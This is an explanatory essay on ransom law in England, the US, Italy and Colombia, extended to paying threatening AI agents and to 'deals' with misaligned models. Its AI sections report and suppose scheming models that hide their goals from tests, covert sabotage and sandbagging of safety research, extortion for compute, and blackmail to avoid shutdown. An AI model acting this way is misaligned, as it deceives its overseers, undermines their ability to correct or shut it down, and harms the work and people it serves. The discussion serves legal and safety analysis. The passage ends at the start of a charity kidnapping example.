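# Is It Legal to Pay a Ransom, and Would It Be Legal to Pay a Threatening AI?

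## What is a ransom, and why might anyone pay an AI?

A ransom is money or another benefit given to someone to end or prevent a harm that the recipient has no right to inflict. In a kidnapping, for example, a family pays the kidnappers to release their captive. Pirates demand ransoms for ships and cargoes, and criminal gangs now demand them for computer files. In most countries, demanding a ransom is a serious crime, but paying one is legal unless terrorist-financing laws or sanctions prohibit the payment. Legislators wrote those rules with human criminals in mind. AI systems can now write messages, break into computers and do skilled work, so a demand might one day come from software with no obvious person behind it. Some researchers have also proposed that AI developers offer to pay their own systems for good behaviour. Whether ransom law would apply to either kind of payment depends first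 on what counts as a ransom.

### Ransom, settlement and extortion

The words "no right to inflict" distinguish a ransom from a settlement, which is an agreement in which each side gives up a claim or a course of action that it was legally free to pursue. Suppose a former patient threatens to sue a hospital over a botched operation, and the hospital pays the patient to drop the claim. That payment is a settlement, because anyone may go to court. If the same patient had copied the hospital's records and asked for money to keep them off the internet, the payment would be a ransom, even if the sum and the pressure on the hospital were the same.

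Extortion is the crime of obtaining a benefit by a wrongful threat. In English law its main form is blackmail, which section 21 of the *Theft Act 1968* defines as an "unwarranted demand with menaces", made with a view to gain or with intent to cause someone loss. A demand with menaces is unwarranted unless the person making it believes both that there are reasonable grounds for the demand and that the menaces are a proper way of reinforcing it. The patient with a genuine grievance and a lawyer would normally believe both. The patient with the copied records might believe the first, if the operation really did go wrong, but would struggle to claim the second. The offence covers demands for any kind of act, and the maximum sentence is fourteen years.

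American federal law reaches a similar result through the idea of consent. The Hobbs Act, the main federal extortion statute, covers private actors who obtain property with the owner's consent when wrongful force, violence or fear induced that consent. Fear of economic harm is enough, according to section 2402 of the US Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual*. So an extortion victim does agree to pay, in a sense, but the other side obtained that agreement wrongfully.

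Ransomware is malicious software that locks or steals data so that attackers can demand payment from its owner. The Home Office's *Ransomware legislative proposals* (2025), a British government consultation, describes three things that attackers sell to their victims: access to the computer system, the data itself, and a promise not to publish what they have taken. Victims with good backups may not need to buy the first two, but backups don't stop attackers from publishing the data. The consultation cites industry estimates that ransomware criminals took in more than $1 billion worldwide in 2023.

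In return for this money, the victim gets only a criminal's promise. Unlike a party to a legal settlement, the victim can't realistically sue if the other side breaks it. In February 2024 an international police operation took control of the systems of LockBit, then the world's most prolific ransomware group, and investigators found data there belonging to victims who had already paid.

### The one who demands, the one who pays and the one who helps

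A ransom involves at least two parties and usually a third.

A ransom demand may come from several people who have never met. LockBit, for example, sold tools and infrastructure to "affiliates", who carried out the attacks. Under this common arrangement, the supplier takes a cut of each ransom. More than one party can therefore be behind a demand, even when everyone involved is human.

Legally, the party that pays is the victim, but someone else often suffers the worst harm. In a kidnapping, the family pays while the hostage is held captive. When criminals lock a hospital's computers, the hospital decides whether to pay while patients wait for treatment. It is hard to demand that people refuse to pay, partly because they are often deciding about someone else's safety.

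A facilitator is an insurer, negotiator, bank or adviser who helps a victim pay. Most companies don't know how to buy cryptocurrency quickly or bargain with a gang, so they hire firms that do. In October 2020, the US Treasury warned banks, cyber insurers and companies that respond to computer break-ins that they might themselves violate American sanctions by handling a ransom for a client (Marañon and Wittes, 2021, *Ransomware Payments and the Law*). Facilitators are a natural target for regulators because they handle ransoms as a business and have a licence or a reputation to lose, while a victim usually faces a demand only once, in a panic.

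### A crime to demand, usually no crime to pay

Almost every state treats the demand as criminal. The United Nations' *International Convention Against the Taking of Hostages* (1979) has 176 parties. Its first article covers anyone who seizes or detains a person and threatens to kill, injure or continue to detain that person in order to compel a third party to do something or refrain from it. States must either prosecute or extradite such offenders. A third party who pays does not commit this offence.

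Paying a ransom is not a crime in most cases. In *Masefield v Amlin* (2011), an insurance dispute about cargo on a ship that Somali pirates had captured, the English Court of Appeal held that "there is no legislation against the payment of ransoms" (quoted by the law firm HFW), so payment was legal. The court also declined to find it contrary to public policy. In the United States, Marañon and Wittes wrote in 2021 that ransomware payments were generally permitted, and objected to this.

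Marañon and Wittes question why American law punishes a company that bribes a foreign official, even if the official asked for the bribe, but tolerates a company that pays a foreign gang. The usual answer is that a briber seeks an advantage, while someone who pays a ransom wants only to get back to where they stood before the crime. Marañon and Wittes accept that the payer is a victim but reply that this "only goes so far", since both payments create a market for corrupt conduct that then harms other people. The Home Office recognises that paying may look like a necessary evil to the organisation under attack, but says that for society it reinforces the criminals' business model. Both claims can be true, which is why the law has never settled comfortably on either. A rule that punishes payers protects future victims at the expense of an identifiable victim who is being extorted now.

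Legislators have so far banned ransom payments only in particular cases. It can be a crime to pay a terrorist group, and it can be unlawful to pay someone on a sanctions list. The Home Office proposed a further category in a consultation in January 2025, and ministers said on 3 December 2026 that they would go ahead. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026) says that a ban will stop hospitals, councils, schools and operators of critical infrastructure from paying ransomware demands. The ban is not yet law, but *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* (Martin, 2026) reports that ministers intend to enact it through a forthcoming National Security Bill. Terrorist-financing and sanctions laws depend on who receives the money, whereas the British ban would depend on who pays it. This difference matters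 when nobody can tell who or what the recipient is.

### Why some researchers want to pay AI systems

*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, defines a misaligned AI roughly as a system that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Developers train a modern AI model by rewarding some outputs over others, rather than writing its goals into it line by line, so it may end up with different goals from the ones they had in mind. If the model can work out that its developers would retrain it or shut it down on discovering its goals, it has a reason to behave well wherever they are likely to check and to pursue those goals only where they are not. Researchers call a system that does this a schemer, and they cannot be sure of catching one because it is good at passing tests.

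A schemer that confesses can expect to lose everything it cares about, so it has no reason to confess. *Risk-Averse AIs* suggests giving it something it would lose by rebelling. In an AI deal, people give an AI system something it wants in return for safe or helpful conduct. In the central example of *Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, the AI has poor alternatives to a deal because it is too weak to have a realistic chance of seizing power and expects a more capable successor to replace it soon. The developer donates money to a foundation whose trustees look after the AI's interests, and most of the money stays in escrow until people can check whether the AI kept its side. In exchange, the AI demonstrates how it is misaligned, stops undermining safety research and reports the security holes it knows about. The deal uses a foundation because an AI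 system is not a legal person and cannot own property, sign a contract or sue anyone who cheats it. It is unclear whether a model wants anything in a stable enough sense to be paid. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* raises a worse problem, that a model offered $5,000 for each piece of evidence of its past scheming might scheme in order to have evidence to sell. Critics of ransom payments have long made much the same argument, that paying kidnappers encourages kidnapping.

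### Three invented cases

**The hospital case.** Hospital staff find one morning that they cannot open any patient records. A message demands cryptocurrency by a deadline. The hospital hires a negotiator, who concludes from the speed and manner of the replies that an AI agent is running the whole operation. An AI agent is a program that plans and carries out long tasks without step-by-step instructions. No gang claims the attack, and nobody admits to running the agent. It may be working for a criminal who prefers to stay quiet, or it may have escaped the control of someone who meant no harm.

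The hospital would be under real pressure to pay. When ransomware struck a pathology provider for London hospitals in June 2024, two hospital trusts had postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures by late September, according to the Home Office. Unlike that attack, the invented one may involve no person who made the demand. Section 21 says that "a person" is guilty of blackmail, so has anyone committed the crime? And can the hospital lawfully send money to a recipient it cannot identify, given that the legality of a payment often depends on who receives it?

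**The disclosure case.** A developer suspects that one of its models is misaligned, but its tests have found no firm evidence. It offers to pay money into a fund for purposes the model chooses if the model produces evidence of misalignment that engineers can verify. The model accepts and points to places in its earlier work where it hid what it was doing.

This is the closest of the three cases to existing practice. Transformer describes an experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of the AI company Anthropic let the model Claude 3 Opus object to tasks it did not want to do, in some versions with a donation of up to $4,000 to causes it chose. The model took the offer more than 75% of the time, and the researchers did donate the money. The money changed the model's behaviour no more than a chance to take its objection to Fish did, so the experiment is weak evidence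 that payment itself works. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* points out that evidence of misalignment is also suited to a sale because the buyer can often check it immediately, whereas a promise never to attempt a takeover might take years to verify.

Nobody has threatened the developer, so the payment looks more like a reward for information than a ransom. But the recipient is the system that hid the information, and it might have kept hiding it if the developer had offered no money. The legal question is whether a payment can be a ransom when the payer proposed it and the recipient made no demand. If it is not a ransom, the developer still needs to know what it is, because a contract requires two legal persons and the developer is the only one here.

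In the sabotage case, a model that does safety research for its developer tells the developer that for months it has deliberately done worse work than it could. It says it will continue unless the developer gives it computing power to use as it likes.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to take seriously the possibility that an AI would secretly sabotage work it objected to. The researchers placed twelve leading models in a simulated AI laboratory, in a project to which the model had objected. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the work in 11 of 20 runs. Another model did so once, and the remaining ten never did, though most of them sometimes intervened without permission and told the team. The researchers looked for situations that would provoke such failures, so the results show that covert sabotage can happen but are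 weak evidence of how often it would. In earlier simulations from the same line of research, models also blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down.

In the invented case, the model has locked no files and taken no hostage. An employee who refuses to work harder without a raise is bargaining lawfully, but one who has been secretly spoiling the firm's work and wants money to stop is in a different position. The model's announcement resembles both, though the comparison is awkward because the model has no employment contract, wages or legal duties to breach. The legal question is whether withheld effort can be a harm that the model has "no right to inflict" when it has no legal rights at all. The answer would determine whether the computing power is a ransom or part of a bargain.

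## Is paying a ransom a crime in itself?

Paying a ransom is not a crime in England or the United States, except in cases involving terrorism or sanctions. The English authority for this comes largely from shipping disputes over who should bear the cost of a hijacking. To settle them, judges first had to decide the legal status of the ransom.

### Masefield v Amlin

Somali pirates seized the tanker *Bunga Melati Dua* in the Gulf of Aden on 19 August 2008, while it was sailing from Malaysia to Rotterdam. One crew member died in the capture. The pirates anchored the ship off Eyl, on the Somali coast, and negotiated with its Malaysian owner, MISC. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Public policy and the payment of ransoms* (2011), MISC paid $2 million. The pirates released the ship, crew and cargo on 29 September.

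The ship was carrying two parcels of biodiesel owned by Masefield, which sold them for about half their insured value after they reached Rotterdam. Masefield claimed roughly $7 million from its insurer, Amlin. Since the pirates had returned the cargo, Masefield had to show that it had completely lost the biodiesel before getting it back. Under the Marine Insurance Act 1906, goods are an actual total loss if their owner is "irretrievably deprived" of them. Masefield said this was true on 18 September, when it formally notified Amlin that it was abandoning the cargo.

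In *Masefield AG v Amlin Corporate Member Ltd* (2010), the shipowner, MISC, had been bargaining with Somali pirates for the release of its ship. Mr Justice David Steel found in the High Court that Somali pirates had so far always released a ship once its owner paid an agreed ransom. Masefield accepted that a ransom might well succeed, but argued that the court should disregard that possibility because paying ransoms was contrary to public policy. Under that doctrine, English judges refuse to give effect to conduct that no statute forbids but that plainly harms the public.

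Masefield compared ransoms to bribes, but Steel was "wholly unpersuaded", as Popham (2025) recounts in *Ransom Payments, Maritime Insurance, and English Common Law*. He accepted that ransoms might encourage piracy. Mondaq's *When pirates strike* reports that he still rejected the argument because English law did not prohibit the payments and because they were often the only way to get a crew out of danger. Somalia had no effective government for diplomats to deal with, and a military rescue would have put the hostages at risk.

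By the time the case reached the Court of Appeal in 2011, both sides accepted that paying a ransom was neither illegal nor against public policy, according to Lloyd's Law Reporter's summary of *Masefield AG v Amlin Corporate Member Ltd* (2011). Masefield now argued more narrowly that paying a ransom was a submission to extortion, and so undesirable that nobody could expect an insured owner to do it. It said the law should therefore treat property as lost if the owner could recover it only by paying a ransom.

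Lord Justice Rix, who gave the court's judgment, rejected this too. An earlier case, *Fender v St John-Mildmay*, had confined public policy to cases where the harm to the public is "substantially incontestable", and he did not think ransoms met that test. He wrote that "there is no universal morality against the payment of ransom", in a passage quoted by 7KBW, the chambers of Amlin's barristers. He saw "conflicting public interests, which push and pull in different directions". The courts had also accepted, in *Royal Boskalis v Mountain*, that a shipowner could recover a ransom from its insurer as a cost of limiting the loss, which would have been odd if public policy condemned such payments.

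Rix was willing to assume that an owner had no duty to pay a ransom, but he did not think this helped Masefield. An owner also has no duty to spend an extravagant sum saving a ship from the rocks, yet the ship does not become a total loss just because the owner is entitled to leave it there. English law therefore allows owners to pay a ransom but does not require them to.

The appeal is slightly weaker authority than its reputation suggests, because the parties had agreed on the point lawyers usually cite it for. But the High Court had decided that point after argument, and Rix endorsed the result. He described the law only "as matters stand at present" and noted that no legislation or international consensus had yet resolved the conflict, so Parliament could still resolve it differently.

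### The Ransom Act 1782

Parliament once banned some ransoms. The Ransom Act 1782 prohibited British subjects from ransoming ships, and the goods on them, that the King's enemies had captured. A merchant who paid was sending money to a country at war with Britain, so the ban resembled a rule against trading with the enemy as much as it reflected any view about how victims should respond to threats.

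Parliament repealed the Act in 1864, and both courts in *Masefield* treated the repeal as a sign that ransoms were lawful. But on the same day, Parliament passed the *Naval Prize Act 1864*. Section 45, preserved in New Zealand Legislation's reprint, allowed the Crown to prohibit or permit ransoms in any particular war, wholly or on conditions. Anyone who paid in breach of the Crown's order faced a fine of up to £500, and any agreement to do so was illegal. This power lasted until the Supreme Court Act 1981 repealed it, according to the British text of the Naval Prize Act.

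In 1864 Parliament replaced a fixed ban with a power to impose one, which did not amount to approving ransoms. Section 45 applied only to ships and goods that an enemy took in war, so it gave the Crown no power over someone who paid a pirate or a kidnapper.

### The Longchamp

On 29 January 2009, four months after the release of the *Bunga Melati Dua*, seven armed pirates boarded another chemical carrier, the *Longchamp*, in the Gulf of Aden and took it to Eyl, where the first ship had also been taken. They demanded $6 million. The owners aimed to settle for $1.5 million and first offered $373,000. After 51 days the two sides agreed on $1.85 million, and the owners arranged for the money to be dropped into the sea near the ship.

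The shipowners then wanted the cargo owners to pay part of the cost under an ancient maritime rule called general average. When someone deliberately spends money to save a ship and its cargo from a shared danger, everyone whose property was at risk contributes in proportion to its value. The expense must be reasonable. In the UK Supreme Court case *Mitsui & Co Ltd v Beteiligungsgesellschaft LPG Tankerflotte MBH & Co KG* (2017), known as *The Longchamp*, everyone accepted that the ransom was reasonable. The cargo owners' share was 14.44%, or about $267,000 of the ransom.

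They disagreed about another $160,000, which the shipowners had spent on wages, food and fuel while they negotiated. The rules let an owner share an extra expense if it replaced another expense that everyone would have had to share. The shipowners said that by paying to keep the ship and crew waiting, they had avoided paying the pirates another $4.15 million. The Court of Appeal thought that haggling over a ransom was part of paying it, and found for the cargo owners.

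The Supreme Court reversed that decision by four to one. Lord Neuberger, for the majority, reasoned that a ship's running costs are a different expense from a larger ransom, and that the running costs had clearly replaced the larger ransom. He noted evidence that no shipowner had ever accepted Somali pirates' opening demand. Lord Mance dissented, partly because he thought the rule did not cover owners who had only done what anyone would expect.

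Nobody in *The Longchamp* argued that ransoms were unlawful, so the case doesn't strengthen the authority for saying they are lawful, but it does show how thoroughly commercial law has accepted them. A court can ask whether a ransom was reasonable much as it would with a repair bill, and an owner who negotiates for a lower ransom can make others share the cost of waiting.

### The American offence of receiving ransom money

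United States federal law has a ransom offence, but it applies to the people who end up with the money. Section 1202 of title 18 of the US Code, headed *Ransom money*, punishes anyone who receives, possesses or disposes of money "delivered as ransom or reward" in connection with a federal kidnapping, if they know where it came from. The maximum sentence is ten years. The section also covers people who knowingly move or handle the proceeds of kidnappings punishable under state law once those proceeds cross a state or national border.

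Section 1202 covers only ransom that has been "delivered", so it does not cover a family's savings until the family has handed them over, and by then someone else has them. The offence applies to the kidnapper and to a friend of the kidnapper who agrees to hide the cash. Congress created no matching general offence for the payer. Section 1202 is also limited to kidnapping, so it does not apply to a ransom for stolen files.

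### Italy and Colombia try a general ban

Italy, which has a long history of kidnapping, has tried to stop families from paying at all. Its Law 82 of 1991 requires magistrates to freeze the assets of a kidnapped person and close relatives so that the family cannot raise the money, and it also restricts ransom insurance. Freezing assets has an advantage over prosecution because it works before the payment and spares the family a trial. But it gives relatives a reason to delay calling the police, because the freeze begins only when the authorities learn of the kidnapping. A family with rich friends or money abroad may be able to pay anyway.

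Colombia's Law 40 of 1993 went further by making it a crime to knowingly take part in a transaction that would fund a ransom. The sentence was one to five years in prison, according to the text published by Función Pública, the country's civil service department. Under that wording, a neighbour who bought a family's farm could go to prison if they knew the family was selling it to pay a ransom.

Colombia's Constitutional Court rejected the ban within the year. In *Sentencia No. C-542/93* (1993), it ruled that the legislature could not criminalize reasonable conduct by which people protect their own or someone else's life and liberty. The court relied on necessity, the principle that the law should not punish a person for causing a lesser harm to prevent a greater one. It thought the principle covered the victim, the victim's relatives and friends, and even society in general. In 1994, another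 ruling, C-213, struck down part of the article on transactions.

The court added that a ban would be unconstitutional even without a criminal penalty. It called such a law absurd, comparing it to a law against dying or falling ill. *Sentencia No. C-542/93* explains that a person who pays a ransom acts unwillingly, or at least with consent impaired by force.

The comparison with illness understates how much choice a family has. Nobody can obey a law against dying, but a family can refuse to pay a kidnapper, and some do. Necessity is the better argument because it can be made while admitting that the family chose to pay. The question is then whether the state can fairly blame them.

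### Should the law leave victims alone?

Someone who breaks down a neighbour's door to pull a child out of a fire has damaged property, but few people would want them prosecuted. A parent who pays a kidnapper seems to be in a similar position, giving up money to save a life, but unlike the broken door, the ransom may harm others by paying for another kidnapping. Whether paying was the lesser harm depends on what the kidnappers do next, which the parent can't know or control.

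Necessity is also a much better defence for some payers than for others. The Colombian ruling is about life and liberty, so it would do little to help a company that pays to keep embarrassing files private. A hospital that pays to restore the systems its patients depend on would have a stronger claim. Similarly, English criminal law usually excuses a person who commits a crime other than murder under a threat of death or serious injury, but not under a threat to property. If Parliament banned all ransoms and left that defence in place, many families could probably still pay without being convicted, and the ban would mainly affect businesses.

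Some payers also have a duty to look after the person in danger. Under English law, parents must protect their young children and employers owe a duty of care to their crews, although people generally have no duty to rescue strangers. These duties do not require anyone to pay a ransom, but a ban could forbid a shipowner to use the one effective means of protecting sailors it had sent into danger. Such a ban is hardest to defend where the state offers no other way to free the hostages. According to Popham, Paul and Rachel Chandler, a British couple whom Somali pirates held hostage, later told MPs that they felt let down by how little their government had done for them.

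A ban would also be hard to enforce. A family that fears prosecution has good reason to hide its negotiations from the police, who then lose their best source of information about the kidnappers. In *Masefield*, Rix cited a shipping industry representative who predicted that a ban would drive payments underground and make the problem "far, far worse". The prediction is plausible, but the industry wanted to keep paying ransoms.

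The argument against allowing ransoms is that they put later victims at risk. The High Court in *Masefield* recorded that in the year to November 2008, pirates released some 30 ships for more than $60 million, or about $2 million a ship. The *Longchamp* arrived at Eyl four months after MISC had paid for its tanker there. A gang that has just earned $2 million from one ship has the means and the motive to look for another, though the timing doesn't prove that MISC's money financed the second attack. Each shipowner who pays gets back a crew and a ship, but also encourages piracy, which increases the risk to everyone who sails past Somalia afterwards.

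In 2010 the British Foreign Office said that no UK law stopped third parties from paying ransoms, but it advised against paying because concessions encouraged more kidnapping. Such advice alone is unlikely to change much. A shipowner whose crew was held captive could agree with it and still pay, because refusing would put its own sailors at risk to protect other people's. Only a rule that bound every shipowner would remove the temptation, and Britain could not impose one by statute.

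David Cameron, then prime minister, proposed a ban on piracy ransoms at a conference on Somalia in 2012. According to Popham, several of the places where the world's merchant ships are registered, including the Marshall Islands, Hong Kong and Singapore, stayed out of the international task force that followed. Shipping companies and insurers objected that a ban would be a humanitarian and environmental disaster. The law firm HFW said the last very large oil tanker captured by pirates had carried about two million barrels of crude, nearly eight times what the *Exxon Valdez* spilled in 1989. Popham suspects that ministers were also thinking of London's earnings from marine insurance and legal work.

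The government gave way in 2015 and promised to keep piracy ransoms legal. That same year, Parliament made it a crime for insurers to reimburse ransoms paid to terrorists. Shipowners could still legally pay pirates who were not terrorists, as *Masefield* had held.

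## When does UK law treat a ransom as terrorist financing?

Under the *Terrorism Act 2000*, paying a ransom is a crime in the UK if the payer knows, or has reasonable cause to suspect, that someone will or may use the money for terrorism. This applies even to relatives and employers who only want a hostage back. The maximum sentence is fourteen years in prison.

The government treats these ransoms differently because, the Home Office argues, the money pays for attacks, including attacks on the UK. According to its *Counter-Terrorism and Security Bill Factsheet*, the terrorist group Islamic State made $35 million to $45 million from kidnapping in the year to September 2014, and the average ransom for a Western hostage was nearly $3 million.

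### What counts as terrorism

Section 1 of the Act defines terrorism as the use or threat of certain kinds of action, with a certain aim and in support of a certain kind of cause.

The action must involve serious violence to a person or serious damage to property, endanger someone else's life, create a serious risk to public health or safety, or be designed to seriously disrupt an electronic system. Seizing a hostage at gunpoint clearly meets this requirement, and a ransomware attack on a hospital probably would too.

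The aim must be to intimidate some or all of the public, or to influence any country's government or an intergovernmental body. Kidnappers who demand the release of prisoners meet this requirement because they are trying to influence a government, but those who quietly ask a family for money may not. However, section 1(3) removes the requirement if the action involves firearms or explosives. When kidnappers carry guns, as they often do, whether they are terrorists depends on their cause.

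The cause must be "political, religious, racial or ideological". The Act does not say what a cause is, a gap that Hall and Cassam (2025), in *'Cause' in the Terrorism Act 2000*, try to fill. Jonathan Hall is the UK's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation and Quassim Cassam is a philosopher. They argue that a cause must go beyond the merely personal, that other people must be able to adopt it, and that it must rest on ideals or values. A wish to get rich fails these tests. Hall and Cassam contrast terrorism with gangland violence, which has far fewer potential perpetrators and targets, whereas anyone who comes to share a terrorist's cause may take up the same violence. (Whether software could have a cause at all is a harder question.)

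Their account isn't binding on a court, but it fits how English law has treated Somali pirates. The pirates had guns and terrified their captives, but they wanted money, so the Court of Appeal could treat ransoms to them as lawful in *Masefield*, more than ten years after Parliament passed the Act. But Hall and Cassam also accept that a person can advance a cause for money. A kidnapper who cares only about his fee may still be committing terrorism if the people who hired him are raising funds for an insurgency.

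The UK's definition of terrorism makes no exception for causes that many people would call just. In *R v Gul* (2013), the UK Supreme Court accepted that it can cover insurgents who attack soldiers in a civil war. *What would a good definition of 'terrorism' look like?* (Tecca, 2026), written for the campaign group Liberty, criticises the definition as "one-size-fits-all" because hundreds of powers and offences depend on it. The same definition applies when police respond to a bomb plot and when a family wants to pay a hostage's ransom.

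Section 1(5) counts action taken for the benefit of a proscribed organisation, which is a group that the Home Secretary has banned for involvement in terrorism, as action taken for the purposes of terrorism. Prosecutors therefore don't have to show that a ransom would have bought weapons. It is enough that the group would have spent it on rent or on food for its members.

### How the offences apply to a ransom

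The financing offences are in Part III of the Act, *Terrorist Property*. The most direct is section 15(3), which makes it an offence to provide money or other property if the provider knows, or has reasonable cause to suspect, that someone will or may use it for terrorism. Under section 15(4), providing money includes giving, lending or otherwise making it available, "whether or not for consideration". In law, consideration is what one side of a bargain gives in exchange for what it gets. Without the quoted words, a family that paid a ransom could have argued that it had bought a person's freedom rather than funded anyone.

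Several people can commit an offence in the course of a single ransom:

| Section | What it prohibits | Who might commit it in a kidnapping |
|---|---|---|
| 15(1) | Inviting someone to provide money | A relative who appeals for donations towards the ransom |
| 15(3) | Providing money | The employer who pays |
| 16(2) | Possessing money | A courier who carries the cash |
| 17 | Joining an arrangement to make money available to someone else | A negotiator who agrees the price |
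| 18 | Helping someone keep or control terrorist property | A banker who moves the ransom for the kidnappers |

For the first four offences, it is enough to have reasonable cause to suspect that the money may be used for terrorism. Section 18 reverses the burden of proof, so the accused must show that they neither knew nor had reasonable cause to suspect that there was a link to terrorist property. Section 17A contains the 2015 offence for insurers.

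An employer can therefore break the law before it pays anyone. If it withdraws $200,000 to pay a group it has reason to think is terrorist and puts the cash in a safe, it already possesses money that may be used for terrorism. Section 17 covers money that "is to be made available", so a negotiator may commit an offence by agreeing the terms, even if the deal then collapses. Under section 15(3), paying an ordinary criminal is also an offence if the payer has reasonable cause to suspect that the criminal may pass the money to terrorists.

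Section 14 defines terrorist property as money or other property likely to be used for terrorism, or the proceeds of terrorism. The definition covers a proscribed organisation's resources, including money that someone has yet to hand over to it. So a family's honestly earned savings can become terrorist property because of where the family plans to send them.

Under money-laundering law, by contrast, property is criminal only if it already represents someone's benefit from crime. *Chapter 3* (2025) of the National Crime Agency's guidance on reporting suspicious activity gives the example of a bank customer about to send legitimate savings to a fraudster. The savings become criminal property only once the fraudster has them. By the same reasoning, a family that pays an ordinary gang from its savings is not laundering money.

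### What "reasonable cause to suspect" means

The leading case on these words concerns Sally Lane and John Letts, whose son Jack left for the Middle East in 2014 and ended up in Islamic State territory in Syria. Prosecutors charged them under section 17 with arranging to send him money. Before the trial, the judge had to decide whether the prosecution must prove that the parents actually suspected the money might be used for terrorism, or only that they had good reason to suspect it.

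The parents relied on a long-standing presumption that Parliament does not intend to convict blameless people. If a statute does not specify the accused's state of mind, courts read in a requirement of a guilty mind. In the UK Supreme Court's *R v Sally Lane and John Letts* (2018), Lord Hughes held for a unanimous court that section 17 does specify the state of mind required. The Acts of 1976 and 1984 had punished people who provided money "knowing or suspecting" that terrorists might use it. In 1989 Parliament replaced "suspecting" with "having reasonable cause to suspect", and Lord Hughes thought it could only have done so to remove the need to prove actual suspicion. He also pointed to section 19 of the 2000 Act, where Parliament wrote "believes or suspects" to require actual suspicion.

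The prosecution must therefore show that a reasonable person with the information available to the accused would, not merely could, suspect that the money might be used for terrorism. Lord Hughes said this was not strict liability, which is liability regardless of what a person knew or intended, because the test depends on the information the accused had.

That protects payers less than it may seem to, because the test is met if a reasonable person would suspect that the money *may* go to terrorism. Section 15(3) uses the same words as section 17, so someone who pays a ransom faces the same test. The test also gives payers a reason not to ask questions, since someone who learns little about the kidnappers has less cause to suspect them. It is unclear how far deliberate ignorance would help, because Lord Hughes referred in one place to the information "known to" the accused and in another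 to the information "available to" them. A charity that had received a warning but not read it could be treated differently depending on which phrase applies.

The parents' trial opened in May 2019. They said they had trusted their son when he told them he was working as a translator and civil administrator. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Sally Lane and John Letts sentenced for sending money to Daesh* (2019) describes messages that showed they knew of his violent views, including a July 2015 post about wanting to carry out a "martyrdom operation" against British soldiers. The police had also warned them not to send money. In September 2015 they sent £233 through an intermediary in Lebanon, and the jury convicted them for it. The judge suspended their fifteen-month sentences. Garden Court Chambers' *John Letts and Sally Lane spared jail following 'terrorism funding' trial* (2019) says he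 did so after accepting that they had not known how the money might be used.

The jury acquitted them on a second count, which appears to relate to an attempt to send money in December 2015, and could not agree on a third, which concerned an attempt in January 2016. The Oxford Times reported that the Crown did not seek a retrial. By December 2015, according to the Jersey Evening Post, the parents said they were acting under duress because they feared their son was in mortal danger. This part of the case comes closest to a ransom, but juries give no reasons, so the acquittal doesn't establish that duress is a defence to funding a terrorist group.

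The September payment was not a ransom, and the parents could at least dispute what their son would do with the money. An employer who paid a proscribed organisation to release a hostage could not make that argument, because the organisation itself would get the money.

### Asking permission

Under the Act, a person who makes a payment with official consent does not commit an offence under sections 15 to 18. Section 21(1) covers payments made with the express consent of a constable (any police officer). Section 21ZA allows a person to disclose their suspicion to the National Crime Agency (NCA), which deals with serious and organised crime, and ask for consent before taking part in the payment. If the NCA does not refuse within seven working days, the law treats it as having consented.

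The seven working days start on the first working day after the request. A charity that applied on a Friday could not treat silence as consent until the end of the Tuesday eleven days later, or later still if there was a bank holiday. The National Crime Agency can decide faster where that might prevent harm to someone, but it does not promise to. A refusal in a terrorism case does not expire, so the payer has no defence unless the agency reverses its decision. In money-laundering cases, a refusal lapses after 31 days unless a court extends it.

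This procedure works better for a bank with a doubtful transfer than for a hostage negotiation. The applicant must describe one specific future payment, with its value, date and destination, and the agency won't consider hypothetical requests or a choice between two payments. If the amount or destination changes, the applicant must report the change and may have to apply again, which restarts the waiting period. The *Longchamp*'s owners, for example, paid about five times their first offer. Kidnappers may also say where they want the money only at the last moment, and the agency warns that it may be unable to grant a defence if it doesn't know the destination. The agency can close an incomplete request, and the applicant then cannot treat the lack of a reply as consent.

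The consent procedure in section 21ZA protects only people who disclose a "suspicion or belief", but *Lane and Letts* established that a person can commit the offence without suspecting anything. A trusting parent has no suspicion to disclose, and although they could still ask a police officer for express consent, they would have little reason to think of it.

The agency received over 400 terrorist-financing requests in the financial year 2023/24, but that total covers requests of every kind and does not show how many were to pay a ransom or how those were answered. Official policy suggests that the agency would normally refuse a request to pay a ransom. In 2015 the government published *Operating within counter-terrorism legislation*, a note for charities, at the request of aid organisations led by Oxfam. The trade magazine Professional Security reported that the note ruled out ransom payments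 from private funds as well as from an organisation's own. An official could lawfully consent to a payment, perhaps so that police could trace the money, but would do so only in unusual circumstances.

Someone who has already become involved can sometimes gain protection by reporting their suspicion. They must do so on their own initiative and as soon as reasonably practicable, and must stop if an officer tells them to. If they report to the NCA under section 21ZB, they also need a reasonable excuse for not having asked first. A person also has a defence if they intended to report and had a reasonable excuse for failing to.

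### The duty to report, and payments abroad

Under section 19, anyone who believes or suspects, because of information from their trade, profession or employment, that another person has committed a terrorist financing offence under sections 15 to 18 must tell the police as soon as reasonably practicable. Failing to do so without a reasonable excuse is an offence with a maximum sentence of five years. Lawyers need not disclose what they learn in privileged conversations with clients. Banks and other businesses in the regulated sector face a stricter duty under section 21A, which also applies where they had reasonable grounds for suspicion but did not suspect anything.

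Employers who suspect that a ransom demand comes from a terrorist group must report it under section 19 even if they do not intend to pay, because terrorists who demand a ransom are inviting someone to provide money for terrorism, which is itself an offence under section 15(1). Section 19 does not apply to a hostage's relatives who learn of the demand at home, but it does apply to unpaid charity trustees, because the *Terrorism Act 2000* treats voluntary work as employment for this purpose. The Charity Commission's *Terrorism Act alert* (2015) warned trustees that failing to report might lead to regulatory action as well as prosecution.

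The Act still applies to a ransom paid through an overseas office. Under section 63, in Part VI, anything done abroad is an offence if it would be one under sections 15 to 18 in the UK. The section is not limited to British citizens or companies. But the NCA considers requests for consent only if they have some link to the UK, so the offence can apply to people who cannot use the agency's consent procedure.

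### A charity with a kidnapped nurse

Suppose a British charity runs a clinic in a region where criminal gangs and a proscribed organisation both take hostages. Armed men seize one of its nurses on the road, then phone to demand $200,000 without saying who they are.

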